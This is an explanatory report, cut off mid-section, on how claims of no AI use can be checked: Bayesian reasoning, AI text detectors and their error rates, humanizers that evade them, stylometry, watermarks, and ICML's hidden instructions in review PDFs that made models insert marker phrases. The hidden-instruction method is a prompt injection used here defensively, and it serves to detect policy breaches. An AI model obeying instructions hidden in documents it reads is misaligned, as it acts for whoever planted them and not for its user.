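# Verifying Claims That No AI Was Used

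## What a claim of no AI use says, and what could count as evidence

A negative claim is a statement that somebody did not do or use something. Food packets have carried such claims for decades ("grown without synthetic pesticides"), and electronics companies claim not to use minerals from war zones. In the past few years, labels, contracts, pledges and draft treaties have begun to rely on claims that nobody used AI, or that nobody used it in some forbidden way.

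Claims of no AI use vary widely. A novelist accepts the terms in the *Human Authored FAQ* of the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, and prints the Guild's "Human Authored" mark on the back cover of a book. A scientist promises not to use a language model when reviewing papers for a conference, as some reviewers for the machine-learning conference ICML have promised. A government promises that nobody on its territory will run a forbidden AI training job, the long computation that produces a new model. The third case is still hypothetical, but people are drafting treaties that would require such a promise.

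The novelist's claim concerns a work. It stays true if she asks a chatbot for recipes and tax advice, as long as she wrote the book's words herself. The reviewer's promise concerns conduct, and the finished review is poor evidence of it. A reviewer who has a model summarise the paper, then writes every sentence of the report herself, has broken her promise even though the report contains no machine-written text. The government's promise covers a whole country, including companies it regulates loosely and military sites it would rather not show anyone. Claims by organisations fall somewhere in between. SigmaLive's *Global push for human-made certification grows* describes a film distributor, The Mise en scène Company, that stamped "No AI was used" on a film. The company was vouching for the habits of writers, editors and composers whom it presumably never watched at work.

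Even a claim about a single work can contain two claims. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026), a proposal for certifying writing sessions, separates the claim that some human composed a text from the claim that a particular human did. For example, a human ghostwriter may have composed a memoir that is credited to someone else.

Authors and peer reviewers also have different reasons to cheat. An author's are mostly commercial. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, a study of Amazon reviews, cites an experiment in which 565 people saw identical paintings under different labels and rated those labelled AI-generated lower for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning. Disclosing AI use can therefore make people value a work less, while hiding it may not hurt sales. Dibia also cites a study of 14,419 self-published novels in which books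 with substantial detected AI text sold at commercial scale, and none of them disclosed it. A peer reviewer who uses AI saves only an evening's work, but is tempted again with every paper.

States have the strongest motive to cheat and face the weakest enforcement. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) points out that no outside authority can force a government to keep an arms-control agreement. Other governments can only respond by imposing sanctions or developing weapons of their own. A state may cheat to gain an advantage, or because it cannot see what its rival is doing and assumes the worst.

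### Where "no AI" begins

Hardly anyone who writes "no AI" means it literally. Word processors use AI to correct spelling, and search engines use it to answer questions. The AI researcher Sasha Luccioni, quoted by SigmaLive, calls AI a spectrum and doubts that a yes-or-no label is adequate.

At the light end of the range, a program fixes spelling or grammar. Further along, a writer uses a chatbot for research, such as finding sources or learning how a 1920s telephone exchange worked. She might also ask it for an outline, or for ideas about who the murderer should be. Editing can range from swapping a single word to recasting sentences to moving chapters. In heavier use, a machine writes drafts that a person reworks. At the far end, a machine writes the text and a person only approves it.

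AI use varies along several scales, so it can't be judged by a single cutoff on one of them. Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, uses separate scales for how much AI altered an existing text (five levels, from no change to restructuring the whole), how a passage was produced (six levels, from fully human to an automated pipeline), and what the writer wanted from the AI. The top level of the last scale is conceptual support, where a model helps to frame the argument. Xexéo treats this separately because a person can rewrite every sentence and still be following a plan that came from a model.

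The biologist and mathematician Santiago Schnell recorded how he made *Who Wrote This?* (2026), his article on the mathematics of detecting AI text. A GPT-5.6 model proposed early structures and titles, found candidate literature and generated portions of early drafts. Schnell chose the problem, checked the literature, corrected the mathematics and rewrote most of the sections. The article would clearly fail a strict rule against AI use. It might come fairly close to passing a rule that counts only machine-written words left in the final text, but it would fail badly under a rule about who supplied the structure.

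Certification schemes differ widely in how much AI use they allow. The Authors Guild allows only de minimis use, meaning use too slight to count, so AI may correct individual words but not rewrite whole sentences. Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* describes a planned scheme that would count a book as human-authored if people created at least half of its content. A novel that is 40% machine-written would fail under the first scheme and pass under the second, even though both marks present a book to shoppers as human-written.

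A vague boundary is a bigger problem than a disputed one because it makes the claim impossible to check. Brundage and colleagues define a verifiable claim as one precise enough to be falsifiable, and complain that claims about AI development are often too vague for anyone to assess. Suppose a book cover reads "made without AI" but the phrase is never defined, and an inspector learns that the author asked a chatbot about train timetables. Nobody can say whether that is a violation. An accused author can always choose a reading of the phrase that makes her innocent, and an honest author cannot find out whether she has complied. The error rates of a check also depend on a definition. Its detection rate is the share of real violations it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of honest cases it wrongly flags, so neither can be calculated until somebody has defined a violation. Schnell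 makes this point about AI detectors, whose published accuracy depends on what their makers chose to count as "AI".

Even a precise rule can be impossible to check from the text if what it prohibits leaves no trace there. *Humanly* (2026), which describes a writing tool that logs how a document was written, notes that a detector working from the final text cannot distinguish a human draft with permitted AI polishing from an AI draft polished by a human. The Authors Guild's mark has the same problem. The Guild considers AI-developed characters and plots to be outside the spirit of the mark, even if the book contains no AI text. Many readers would agree with that rule, but they couldn't tell from the book whether the writer had followed it.

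### Why buyers cannot judge for themselves

A shopper can see a shirt's colour before buying it and judge a restaurant's soup by tasting it, but some products have qualities that stay hidden even after use. Economists call these products credence goods, because the buyer has to take the seller's word, and trace the idea to Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes two uses of the term. In one, the buyer does not know what she needs but can observe how well what she got has served her, as with a car repair. In the other, the product has qualities that are expensive to judge even after purchase. A claim of no AI use belongs with the second group, because a reader can finish and reread a novel without learning whether AI helped write it.

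In experiments, most people could not reliably tell AI-written text from human writing, though many of the experiments used models much weaker than today's. Dibia summarises six in which 4,600 participants tried to tell AI-written self-descriptions from human ones and were right 50–52% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. In another study, training raised people's accuracy only to about 55%. However, people who use language models daily for their own writing picked out AI-generated non-fiction with high accuracy. A few buyers can therefore sometimes tell, but the rest have no easy way of knowing which confident reviewers have that ability.

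*Beauty Is Human* (2026), a study of how people judge unlabelled pictures, found that they tend to attribute the works they like to human makers, whoever or whatever made them. A good AI-made picture is therefore more likely to pass as human work. Ratings are also weak evidence of authorship. In Dibia's sample of 78 Amazon bestsellers, the book that drew the most suspicion had 4.1 stars, although half of its critical reviews alleged AI authorship. The study measured suspicion rather than authorship, so it is unknown whether those reviewers were right.

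Readers usually don't find out when a book's claim of no AI use is false, so a dishonest author rarely loses customers the way a seller who cheats on ordinary goods eventually does. An honest author also has no easy way to stand apart from a dishonest one who prints the same words on the cover. A conference organiser who receives a review is in much the same position as the reader, and so is a government that receives a treaty partner's assurance. All of them depend on evidence from outside the book, review or assurance itself.

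### Bounded and open negatives

Critics of these labels often ask for proof, and defenders often reply that nobody can prove a negative. John Degen, a novelist who helped set up the Writers' Union of Canada's label in November 2026, gives a version of this reply in *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (2026), on his blog, The Book (and Bird) Room. He writes that critics focus on the need for absolute proof, whereas his own declaration is a promise to the reader.

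A negative can be proved if it concerns a bounded space that someone can observe completely, so the saying that you can't prove a negative is false as it stands. Anyone can prove that a shelf holds no red books by looking at every book on it, because the shelf has ends, the searcher examines everything between them, and a red book would look red. Searching a city for a red book without finding one makes it more likely that the city has none, but doesn't prove it, because there is always somewhere else to look.

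Some claims of no AI use cover only what someone observed, and others go further. If an invigilator searches a student for devices and watches her write with pen and paper in a bare room for three hours, the claim that she used no AI during those hours is about as secure as any claim about human behaviour. But she may have memorised a machine-written essay the night before, so the invigilator's observations can't establish where her ideas came from.

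A claim of no AI use is much harder to verify for a novel. The author may have worked on it for four years, in several houses, with a phone in her pocket. A reviewer has a couple of weeks and can use any device. Fully observing either of them would require a degree of surveillance that most people would refuse.

The state's case is mixed, which is one reason it interests arms-control specialists. Brundage and colleagues observe that computing chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and track, and that each performs a finite and known number of operations per second. Code, data and finished models, by contrast, can be copied with almost no effort. A claim that no chip on a given list ran a forbidden job last year might therefore come close to a bounded negative. Extending that claim to the whole country requires showing that the list is complete, and the claim that there are no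 other chips is an open negative.

One sensible response is to replace an open-ended claim with a narrower one that somebody can check. This is often the best option, provided nobody presents the narrower claim as the broader one. "The author wrote this text in a monitored editor" is a useful claim, but weaker than "no AI".

### Four sources of evidence

The evidence for a negative claim comes from four places, and most real schemes combine two or more of them.

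A product test examines the finished work for traces of how it was made. Laboratories test for pesticide residues this way, and AI detectors try to do the same with prose. Such a test is cheap and needs no cooperation from the maker, but the work may not preserve evidence of how it was made. Schnell sets out the steps between a detector's score and an accusation: from a resemblance to machine text, to a conclusion about the kind of source, to a claim about what a particular person did, to a claim that the person broke a rule. Each step needs further evidence. Similarly, a review that doesn't resemble machine text could still come from a reviewer who had a chatbot read the paper for her.

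Process records are evidence gathered while the work is under way, such as drafts, logs, a camera's signed files, or an invigilator's notes. Degen says he has years of drafts behind his novel, though he doesn't want to spend his time presenting them. These records can capture information that the finished text has lost. They can also be incomplete, and someone who knows that an inspector will ask for drafts can fake them.

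An auditor can check some claims by comparing inputs with outputs. If a farm sells more organic wheat than its certified fields could have grown, some of the wheat came from elsewhere, and the auditor does not need to know where. The same reasoning applies to a data centre whose chips did more work than its operator has reported. This method requires an input that is scarce and countable, as large-scale computing may be. It does not work for a novelist's access to a chatbot, because a few minutes on a borrowed phone would be enough to plot a book.

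Testimony backed by penalties is a signed statement, or attestation, from the party making the claim, who faces a penalty if it is false. The Authors Guild relies on this because it knows of no truly reliable test for AI-generated material. An author who lies breaches a licence and risks substantial damages. The Guild compares its system to ordinary book contracts, in which authors warrant that their work is original and publishers do not check before signing. The comparison is a fair reply to the objection that a signature means nothing, but a penalty deters less when it is less likely to be imposed. If a false label earns an author $3,000 and the damages are $10,000, lying is profitable on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 30%. Testimony therefore depends on the other three sources, or on informers, to make exposure likely enough to deter lying.

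### What a passed test is worth

Suppose a work goes through a check and passes. How likely is it that somebody used AI all the same? The answer depends on three numbers. Let p be the chance of AI use before the test, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Then

**chance of AI use after a pass = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]**

The formula is a form of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. To see where it comes from, suppose 1,000 books claim to be free of AI and 10% of the claims are false, so 100 books used AI and 900 did not. A test with a detection rate of 80% flags 80 of the 100 and passes the other 20. With a false positive rate of 1%, it wrongly flags 9 of the 900 and passes 891. In total, 911 books pass and 20 of them used AI, so the chance that a book that passed used AI is 20/911, or about 2.2%.

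If the detection rate falls to 20%, the test misses 80 violators and 971 books pass. The chance that a book that passes is a violator's is then 80/971, or about 8.2%, compared with 10% before the test. A certificate based on this check would be accurate about the result but would give the buyer almost no new information.

The table keeps the false positive rate at 1% and varies the other two numbers.

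| Detection rate | Chance of AI use after a pass, if it was 1% before | If it was 10% before | If it was 50% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8% | 8.2% | 44.7% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 5.3% | 33.6% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 95% | 0.05% | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The bottom row corresponds to the shelf of books. If a search is certain to find the thing whenever it is there, finding nothing establishes that it is absent, whatever anyone believed beforehand. The rows above are open negatives, because the search could have missed something.

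The false positive rate has little effect on the chance that a passing book used AI. In the first example, raising the rate from 1% to 10% raises that chance only from 2.2% to 2.4%. The rate matters much more to anyone whose book is flagged, because the same change cuts the share of flagged books that really used AI from about 90% to less than half. In a starker example from Schnell, 1% of a class's essays are AI-generated and a detector is right 95% of the time on both human and AI essays, yet only about 16% of its flags are correct. A developer worried about false accusations will sensibly set a detector to flag less often, which usually means it misses more AI use. That trade-off suits a school deciding whom to accuse, but not an organization deciding which works to certify.

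Nobody knows p for "human-written" labels, and it may change. Heavy penalties should lower it, while a label that raises a book's price may attract people who want to hide their AI use. A second test helps only to the extent that it fails for different reasons from the first. In the worked example, passing two independent tests with 80% detection would lower the chance of AI use to about 0.5%. But if one round of rewording defeats both tests, passing the second adds no evidence.

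The detection rate is the most misleading of the three, because testers often measure it on violators who were not trying to hide. If an author runs her chapters through a detector and revises them until they pass, that detector has almost no chance of catching her, whatever rate its maker advertises. Similarly, if a government has one secret data centre, the relevant rate is the chance that inspectors find it, and catching every violation at the sites the government has opened to them does little to raise that chance.

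## Testing the finished work: AI detectors and authorship forensics

An AI text detector is a program that scores how closely a finished text resembles machine writing. Schools, publishers and scientific conferences pay for commercial detectors such as Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. Authorship forensics is much older and is used to determine which of several people wrote a disputed text. Both methods examine only the finished text.

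### How a detector works

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, built detectors from scratch and described each step. They took the abstracts of 4,000 papers published in the journal PNAS between 2009 and 2018. For each abstract, they had a language model list the key points and then expand the list into a new abstract. This gave them pairs of texts on the same subject, one written by a person and one by the model. Matching the subjects matters because a detector trained on human essays about gardening and AI essays about tax would mostly learn to distinguish gardening from tax.

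They then trained a small language model on about 3,200 of the pairs until it scored the rewrites high and the originals low. To set the threshold for flagging an abstract as AI-written, they scored about 31,000 other human abstracts and chose the score that 1% of them exceeded. This fixed the false positive rate in advance, at least for abstracts of this kind. They still had to measure how many AI rewrites the detector caught.

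Raising a detector's threshold to avoid false accusations makes it miss more AI text. How much more depends on how far apart its scores for human and AI text are. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared 1,992 human passages with AI versions of them. Raising Pangram's threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 cut its false positives from 0.1% to zero and increased the share of GPT-4.1 text it missed from 0.5% to 1.6%, and most schools would accept the error rates at either setting.

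Nakajima and Mizuno found a much worse trade-off between missing AI rewrites and flagging human abstracts when they tried to cover 23 AI models at once. They first ran 23 detectors, one per model, and counted an abstract as AI-written if any detector flagged it. This caught nearly every rewrite but also flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of the human abstracts, but it missed a third of the rewrites by the newest model, Meta's Muse-Glimmer. Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution first decide what rate of false accusations it can tolerate, then compare detectors at that rate.

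### How often detectors accuse human writers

Pangram advertises 99.98% accuracy, according to the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre in Oxford. The company also publishes a false positive rate of about 1 in 10,000, which Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) cite in their study of detectors, *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*. Independent tests have produced false positive rates close to the company's figure.

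Jabarian and Imas found that, at a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of their 1,992 human passages as AI-written and GPTZero flagged 0.7%. Nakajima and Mizuno found that Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. On peer reviews from 2017 and earlier, Saha and colleagues measured false positive rates of 0% for Pangram and 1% for GPTZero. The research group Epoch AI tested 495 passages by 99 established writers in 2026. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, while Originality.ai flagged 19. Sixteen of the 19 were fiction, about a tenth of the fiction passages tested.

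*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) tested detectors under more realistic conditions, using applications to an American master's programme from before and after ChatGPT's release. Among people who applied before the release, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 0.8% and Pangram from 0.3%. These rates are per applicant, and each applicant had submitted several essays, so each had several chances to be falsely flagged. Earlier research had raised concerns that detectors are more likely to falsely flag people writing in a second language, but this study found no evidence of a higher false positive rate among international applicants.

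All these rates come from old writing, because only old writing is certain to be human. Saha and colleagues point out that the detectors may have trained on some of the same texts, which would make them look more accurate than they are. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) could not be sure that their newer texts were human. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of their 306 abstracts from 2013–15. Among 336 abstracts from 2023–25, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%, and Pangram's rate ranged from 2.1% in chemistry to 26.6% in theology. Many of the later authors probably used AI, but theologians may also write in a way that triggers the detectors, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

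Even a low false positive rate produces many false accusations when a detector checks many texts. Saha and colleagues note that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS handled over 75,000 reviews in 2025, so a false positive rate of 0.1% would mean 75 false accusations if people had written all the reviews. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, decided to use detectors only to pick out papers and reviews for a closer look. It acts only if a senior reviewer finds concrete evidence, such as invented references.

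Results also depend heavily on the detector. The Authors Guild's *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* tested five detectors on ten of the Guild's own articles, all from 2022 or earlier. Pangram scored every article at 0% AI. ZeroGPT scored an obituary of Joan Didion at 66%, and Sidekicker.ai scored all ten articles between 71% and 100%. A high score from either of those last two tools is weak grounds for accusing an author of using AI.

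In May 2026 readers noticed that the AI detector Pangram scored "The Serpent in the Grove", a winning story by Jamir Nazir in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, as 100% AI-generated. People mocked Granta, the literary magazine that had published the story, for asking the chatbot Claude for an opinion. There was no finding of misconduct against Nazir, and the story went on to win the overall prize, but by then he had already been publicly accused on the basis of a detector score.

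### How often AI text gets through

Current detectors catch nearly all text that a model writes from a simple prompt. In Epoch AI's test, three models each wrote 99 passages from prompts such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". Pangram caught all 297, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two.

Detectors miss more AI text when the user puts some effort into the prompt. Epoch AI also gave the models five real passages by a particular author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of these imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Most of Pangram's and GPTZero's misses were in scientific writing. Each missed about a quarter of the scientific imitations, but Pangram missed only 1% of the fiction and GPTZero 2%. This gap may not hold for other models or for more than one round of prompting.

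The table shows how much the share of missed text depends on what happened to the text. Some detectors can return a "mixed" verdict, which is counted as a catch in the Epoch AI and Saha rows because mixed text would break a rule against all AI use. Counting it this way slightly lowers the imitation figures. Karr and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.5 on the detector's score.

| How the text was made | Missed by Pangram | Missed by GPTZero | Tested by |
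|---|---|---|---|
| AI, simple prompt | 0% | 1% or less | Epoch AI |
| AI imitating a named author | 6% | 9% | Epoch AI |
| Human peer review polished by AI | 75% | 11% | Saha and colleagues |
| Human abstract from 2013–15 reworded by AI | 36% | 62% | Karr and colleagues |
| AI peer review put through a humanizer | 7% | 13% | Saha and colleagues |
| AI abstract put through a humanizer | 96% or more | 96% or more | Karr and colleagues |

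Pangram's 75% on polished reviews partly reflects a design choice, because its software labels a text AI-assisted only when the editing exceeds a threshold. That is reasonable for a school that permits light polishing. But a certifier that forbids light polishing and relies on Pangram is in practice enforcing Pangram's threshold instead of its own ban.

A humanizer is a program that rewords AI text to get it past detectors. The last two rows show very different detection rates for the same humanizer, Undetectable AI. Counting "mixed" verdicts as catches explains some of the gap, but even without them Pangram caught 45% of the humanized reviews, against less than 4% of the humanized abstracts. The rest may come from the humanizer's settings, the versions of the software or the kind of text. A detector's results against one humanizer are also a poor guide to its results against another. Jabarian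 and Imas tested StealthGPT and found that Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages, while GPTZero missed around half or more in most genres.

Short texts are harder to classify because they contain less evidence. Jabarian and Imas tested detectors on product reviews written by Claude Opus 4. GPTZero missed 5% of all the reviews and 12% of those under 50 words, while Pangram missed 0.5% and 1.5%.

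Detectors can also fail on new models. Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors on each company's older models and tested them on its next one. The detectors caught more than 85% of the text from 18 of the 20 new models, but only 27% from GPT-5 and 4% from Muse-Glimmer, the two models whose vocabulary had shifted furthest from their predecessors'. Pangram missed only 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites but 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. Retraining only on new models doesn't solve the problem, because detectors trained on OpenAI's latest models caught almost none of the text by GPT-4, which was three years old.

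Anyone can also search for a detector's weaknesses, and a single journalist found one in Pangram. Alexios Mantzarlis, co-founder of the digital-deception outlet Indicator, noticed that it did badly on AI text that rhymed, repeated itself or used archaic language. He produced 588 samples with those features, and Pangram labelled 86% of them human, according to the Reuters Institute. Few people want to publish a novel written that way, so the result doesn't estimate how often Pangram misses AI text in practice.

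Running two detectors is of limited help because they can disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI through GPTZero, which labelled 108 of them human. An editor has no obvious way to tell which detector is right.

### The argument over whether detection is possible

In 2023 computer scientists were debating whether AI text would remain detectable. In *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan and colleagues proved an upper limit on any detector's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen AI text higher than a randomly chosen human text. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

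The limit depends on the total variation distance, or TV, between human and AI text. Imagine every possible test that sorts texts into "flag" and "pass". For each test, take the share of AI texts it flags and subtract the share of human texts it flags. TV is the largest difference that any test could achieve. It is 0 if the two kinds of text are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that

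**AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2**

A detector that wrongly flags a share x of human texts can catch at most a share x + TV of AI texts, up to 100%. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate, so the formula gives the area under this upper limit. With TV = 0.2, it gives 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. Given pairs of one human and one AI text, even an ideal detector would then rank about a third wrongly, and at a false positive rate of 1% it could catch at most 21% of AI texts. Sadasivan and colleagues expected TV to shrink as models learned to write more like people.

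Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that detection becomes more accurate with more text. If a habit of phrasing appears in 60% of AI texts and 40% of human ones, and nothing else distinguishes them, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.2 and a single text is weak evidence. But given 101 texts from one source, a detector that checks whether most of them show the habit will be right about 98% of the time.

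The reply holds only if the samples are independent of one another and come from the same kind of source, and if the detector has found the difference between human and AI text. A conference chair with one suspicious review has only one short sample. A novel is longer, but its sentences depend on each other, and if a model wrote only one chapter, averaging over the whole book will obscure the evidence.

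Both papers are now mostly of historical interest. The total variation distance (TV) between human and unedited AI text turned out to be large. The lowest AUROC that Jabarian and Imas recorded for Pangram on any full set of passages was 0.998, which requires a TV of at least 0.93 by Sadasivan's formula. The theorem still holds, and a writer can lower TV by editing or disguising a model's output, but a detector's failure on such text doesn't prove that no better detector could succeed.

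General-purpose models have since become able to detect plain AI text as an ordinary ability. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 36,427 documents with a simple prompt. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts, as did Pangram. Of 9,687 English texts known to be human, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, so the Pangram figures aren't fully independent.

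Desai and colleagues also asked the models who had supplied a text's ideas, which matters for any rule against using AI to plot. In a small sample of stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 attributed the ideas to AI in 98% of cases, based on signs such as stock plot choices and a moral stated outright. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 64% and Gemini 4 Argon in 30%. Borrowed ideas can therefore leave traces, at least when a person retells a machine's whole story. A single twist taken from a chatbot would presumably leave much fainter ones.

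### Comparing a text with its supposed author

Authorship forensics, or stylometry, relies on habits that writers hardly notice. The classic method counts function words, such as "the", "by" and "upon", which depend little on the subject. A writer uses them at fairly steady rates from one topic to the next.

The best-known example concerns the Federalist Papers, 85 essays that argued for the proposed American constitution in 1787–88 under a shared pen name. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison both claimed to have written twelve of them. In *Inference and Disputed Authorship* (1964), the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace measured how often each man used particular words in essays known to be his. Hamilton wrote "upon" about three times per thousand words, and Madison about once in four thousand. Mosteller and Wallace used Bayes' theorem to combine the evidence from 30 such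 words, whose frequencies in a disputed essay shifted the odds towards one man or the other. The odds favoured Madison for all twelve, and overwhelmingly for all but one.

John Burrows, a literary scholar, published a simpler and more general method in 2002, now called Burrows's Delta. It takes the most common words in a collection of texts, perhaps 150 of them, and scores each text on each word by how many standard deviations the word's frequency lies above or below the collection's average. Delta is the average gap between the disputed text's scores and a candidate's, ignoring whether each gap is positive or negative. Suppose there are only three words, and the disputed text scores +1.0, −0.5 and +0.2. A candidate with +0.8, −0.9 and 0.0 has gaps of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, so Delta is about 0.27. Another candidate with −0.6, +0.5 and +1.0 has a Delta of about 1.13, so the first candidate is the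 more likely author.

Delta always identifies one candidate as the closest match, even if neither candidate wrote the text. Mosteller and Wallace's calculation depended on historians having already narrowed the authorship of the disputed Federalist essays to Hamilton and Madison. If a third man had written one of the essays, the method would still have favoured one of those two.

Desai and colleagues measured how much a list of candidates helps a model identify an author. They gave Claude Fable 5.2 2,000 unpublished anonymous peer reviews from 2020 and asked who wrote each one. It named the right person 55% of the time with no list, and 76% when it could choose from 3,672 published reviewer names. The 55% is high enough to matter to anyone who reviews anonymously. But the method depends on the model having seen plenty of the person's writing. On a separate set of short stories, Claude Opus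 5.5 identified none of the 91 stories by authors it didn't know.

An examiner testing a claim of no AI use has no fixed list of possible authors. If the author didn't write the text alone, any model could have been used, with any prompt and any amount of editing. The examiner has to decide how much the text must differ from the author's earlier work before concluding that someone or something else wrote it, and a person's writing also changes with age, genre and editor. Mantzarlis suggests that a newspaper editor with doubts about a reporter could compare new articles with old ones, but only as part of an inquiry that also includes talking to the reporter.

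A close match with earlier work is also weaker evidence than it used to be, because models can imitate a writer's style. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit accounts, then asked the same model who had written them. For accounts that it knew well and could recognise from their real comments, it attributed at least one of the two fakes to the account it had imitated 45% of the time. Stylometry would need to distinguish such imitations from the writer's own work, which they are meant to resemble.

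The earlier writing used for comparison may also come from a model. In the 2025 admissions round that Isley and colleagues studied, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants, all of whom had signed a statement that they had not used generative AI. If the same chatbot wrote an applicant's old and new essays, they would match. Only writing from before late 2022 is safe to compare against, and a young author may not have any.

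### Why a missing watermark shows little

Some AI companies add a hidden signal, or watermark, to what their models produce. Google's SynthID alters an image's pixels in a pattern that people can't see but software can find. For text, it slightly shifts the model's choices between suitable words, and a checker with the right key can test for the shift.

Detecting a watermark is strong evidence that the company's model helped produce the work, but failing to detect one is only weak evidence that no AI was used, because not every AI company adds them. The Reuters Institute reports that OpenAI has adopted SynthID for images but other competitors have not. A person can also run a freely downloadable model without watermarking, or rewrite a marked text until the pattern fades.

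### Images and music

Image and music detectors also learn from human and AI examples, and have similar trouble with altered files and new models. *AI-Generated Music Detection and Its Challenges* (2025), by researchers at the streaming service Deezer, describes a detector that was 99.8% accurate in their tests, but warns that manipulated audio and unfamiliar generators could defeat it. Such detectors look for traces of synthetic sound, so a band's own recording of an AI-composed tune would probably pass.

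Human-made images have also been falsely flagged. In June 2024 TechCrunch reported that Instagram had put a "Made with AI" label on real photographs, including one by Pete Souza, a former White House photographer. Souza suspected that a step in his editing software had triggered the label. Meta, Instagram's owner, later changed the wording to "AI info", which is less likely to be wrong but tells viewers less.

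### What a clean result supports

Suppose 10% of authors who claim to have used no AI are lying, and a publisher checks all the manuscripts with Pangram. The chance that a manuscript involved AI despite passing depends on how the liars used it. If they all submitted plain AI text and Pangram caught 97% of it, the formula for a passed test gives a chance of about 0.3%. If they had a model polish their own drafts, and Pangram's detection rate for peer reviews also applied to manuscripts, the chance would be 7.7%. If they all used Muse-Glimmer to rewrite human text, it would be 8.1%. With the humanizer that Karr and colleagues tried, it would be 9.7%, almost the same as the 10% before the check.

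A clean result from a good detector is therefore decent evidence that a text is not the unedited output of a model the detector can recognise. A publisher that uses detectors to certify books can fairly claim that much, and the check would stop the laziest cheats. But a clean result is poor evidence that no AI polished the prose, and even poorer evidence that the author did her own research. A certificate should also name the detector's version and the date of the check. On 30 September 2026, Pangram retired the version that Nakajima and Mizuno had tested, soon after they finished.

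## Hidden markers: how a conference caught reviewers who had promised not to use AI

A planted marker is a hidden signal placed in material so that a forbidden use of the material leaves a trace. In early 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) planted markers in the papers it sent out for review, after thousands of its reviewers had agreed not to use a language model. ICML then only had to search each review for two phrases it had chosen, whereas an AI detector relies on a text's style. The case is unusually well documented because the organisers also ran an experiment and an anonymous survey on the same pool of reviewers.

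### The promise

In 2026, ICML had 24,661 submissions and almost 18,000 reviewers. Many of the reviewers were also authors, because each submission had to nominate one of its authors to review other people's papers. ICML calls them reciprocal reviewers.

The previous year's conference had banned all use of language models in reviewing. For 2026 the organisers offered two policies, which Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) announced in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*. Policy A prohibited language models at every stage, although the final wording excused inadvertent use through tools such as search engines and grammar checkers. Policy B let reviewers use a model to understand a paper or polish a review, but not to judge the paper or write the review. Authors could require Policy A for their own paper, but any of them who were also reviewers then had to follow it too.

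*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of the 16,824 reviewers who stated a preference, about 16% preferred Policy A, 34% preferred Policy B, and half would accept either. The organisers assigned nobody who preferred Policy B to Policy A. These figures cover the main track, which received 97% of submissions. The only main-track reviewers without a choice were 486 late recruits, who all had to follow Policy A. Position papers, which argue for a viewpoint, had a separate pool of reviewers, all of whom ICML banned from using language models.

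On the review form, ICML then asked each reviewer to affirm that they had followed their assigned policy and warned that a breach could lead to the rejection of their own papers. The organisers hoped people would comply more readily with a rule they had accepted. They had surveyed a small number of past reviewers and concluded, with heavy caveats, that non-compliance would be "non-negligible, but not rampant".

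### The check and its results

For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000. They added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to a person reading the page but readable by a language model, to include both phrases in any review. If a reviewer gave the file to a model and pasted the answer into the review form, the review would usually contain both phrases. Software searched every review for its paper's two phrases. A person then checked each match, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only mentioning it.

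The organisers announced the results in March 2026. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, reported that the check had flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers under Policy A. The organisers deleted those reviews. Of these reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, and ICML rejected the 497 papers they had submitted, about 2% of all submissions. The rejections also affected their co-authors, whether or not they knew how the reviews had been written. The organisers removed 51 reviewers from the pool and deleted all their reviews because the check had flagged more than half of each person's reviews.

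The organisers said they were judging only whether the reviewer had used a model at some point, not the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions. Some of the reviewers wrote in to accept responsibility.

### Why a wrongful flag was so unlikely

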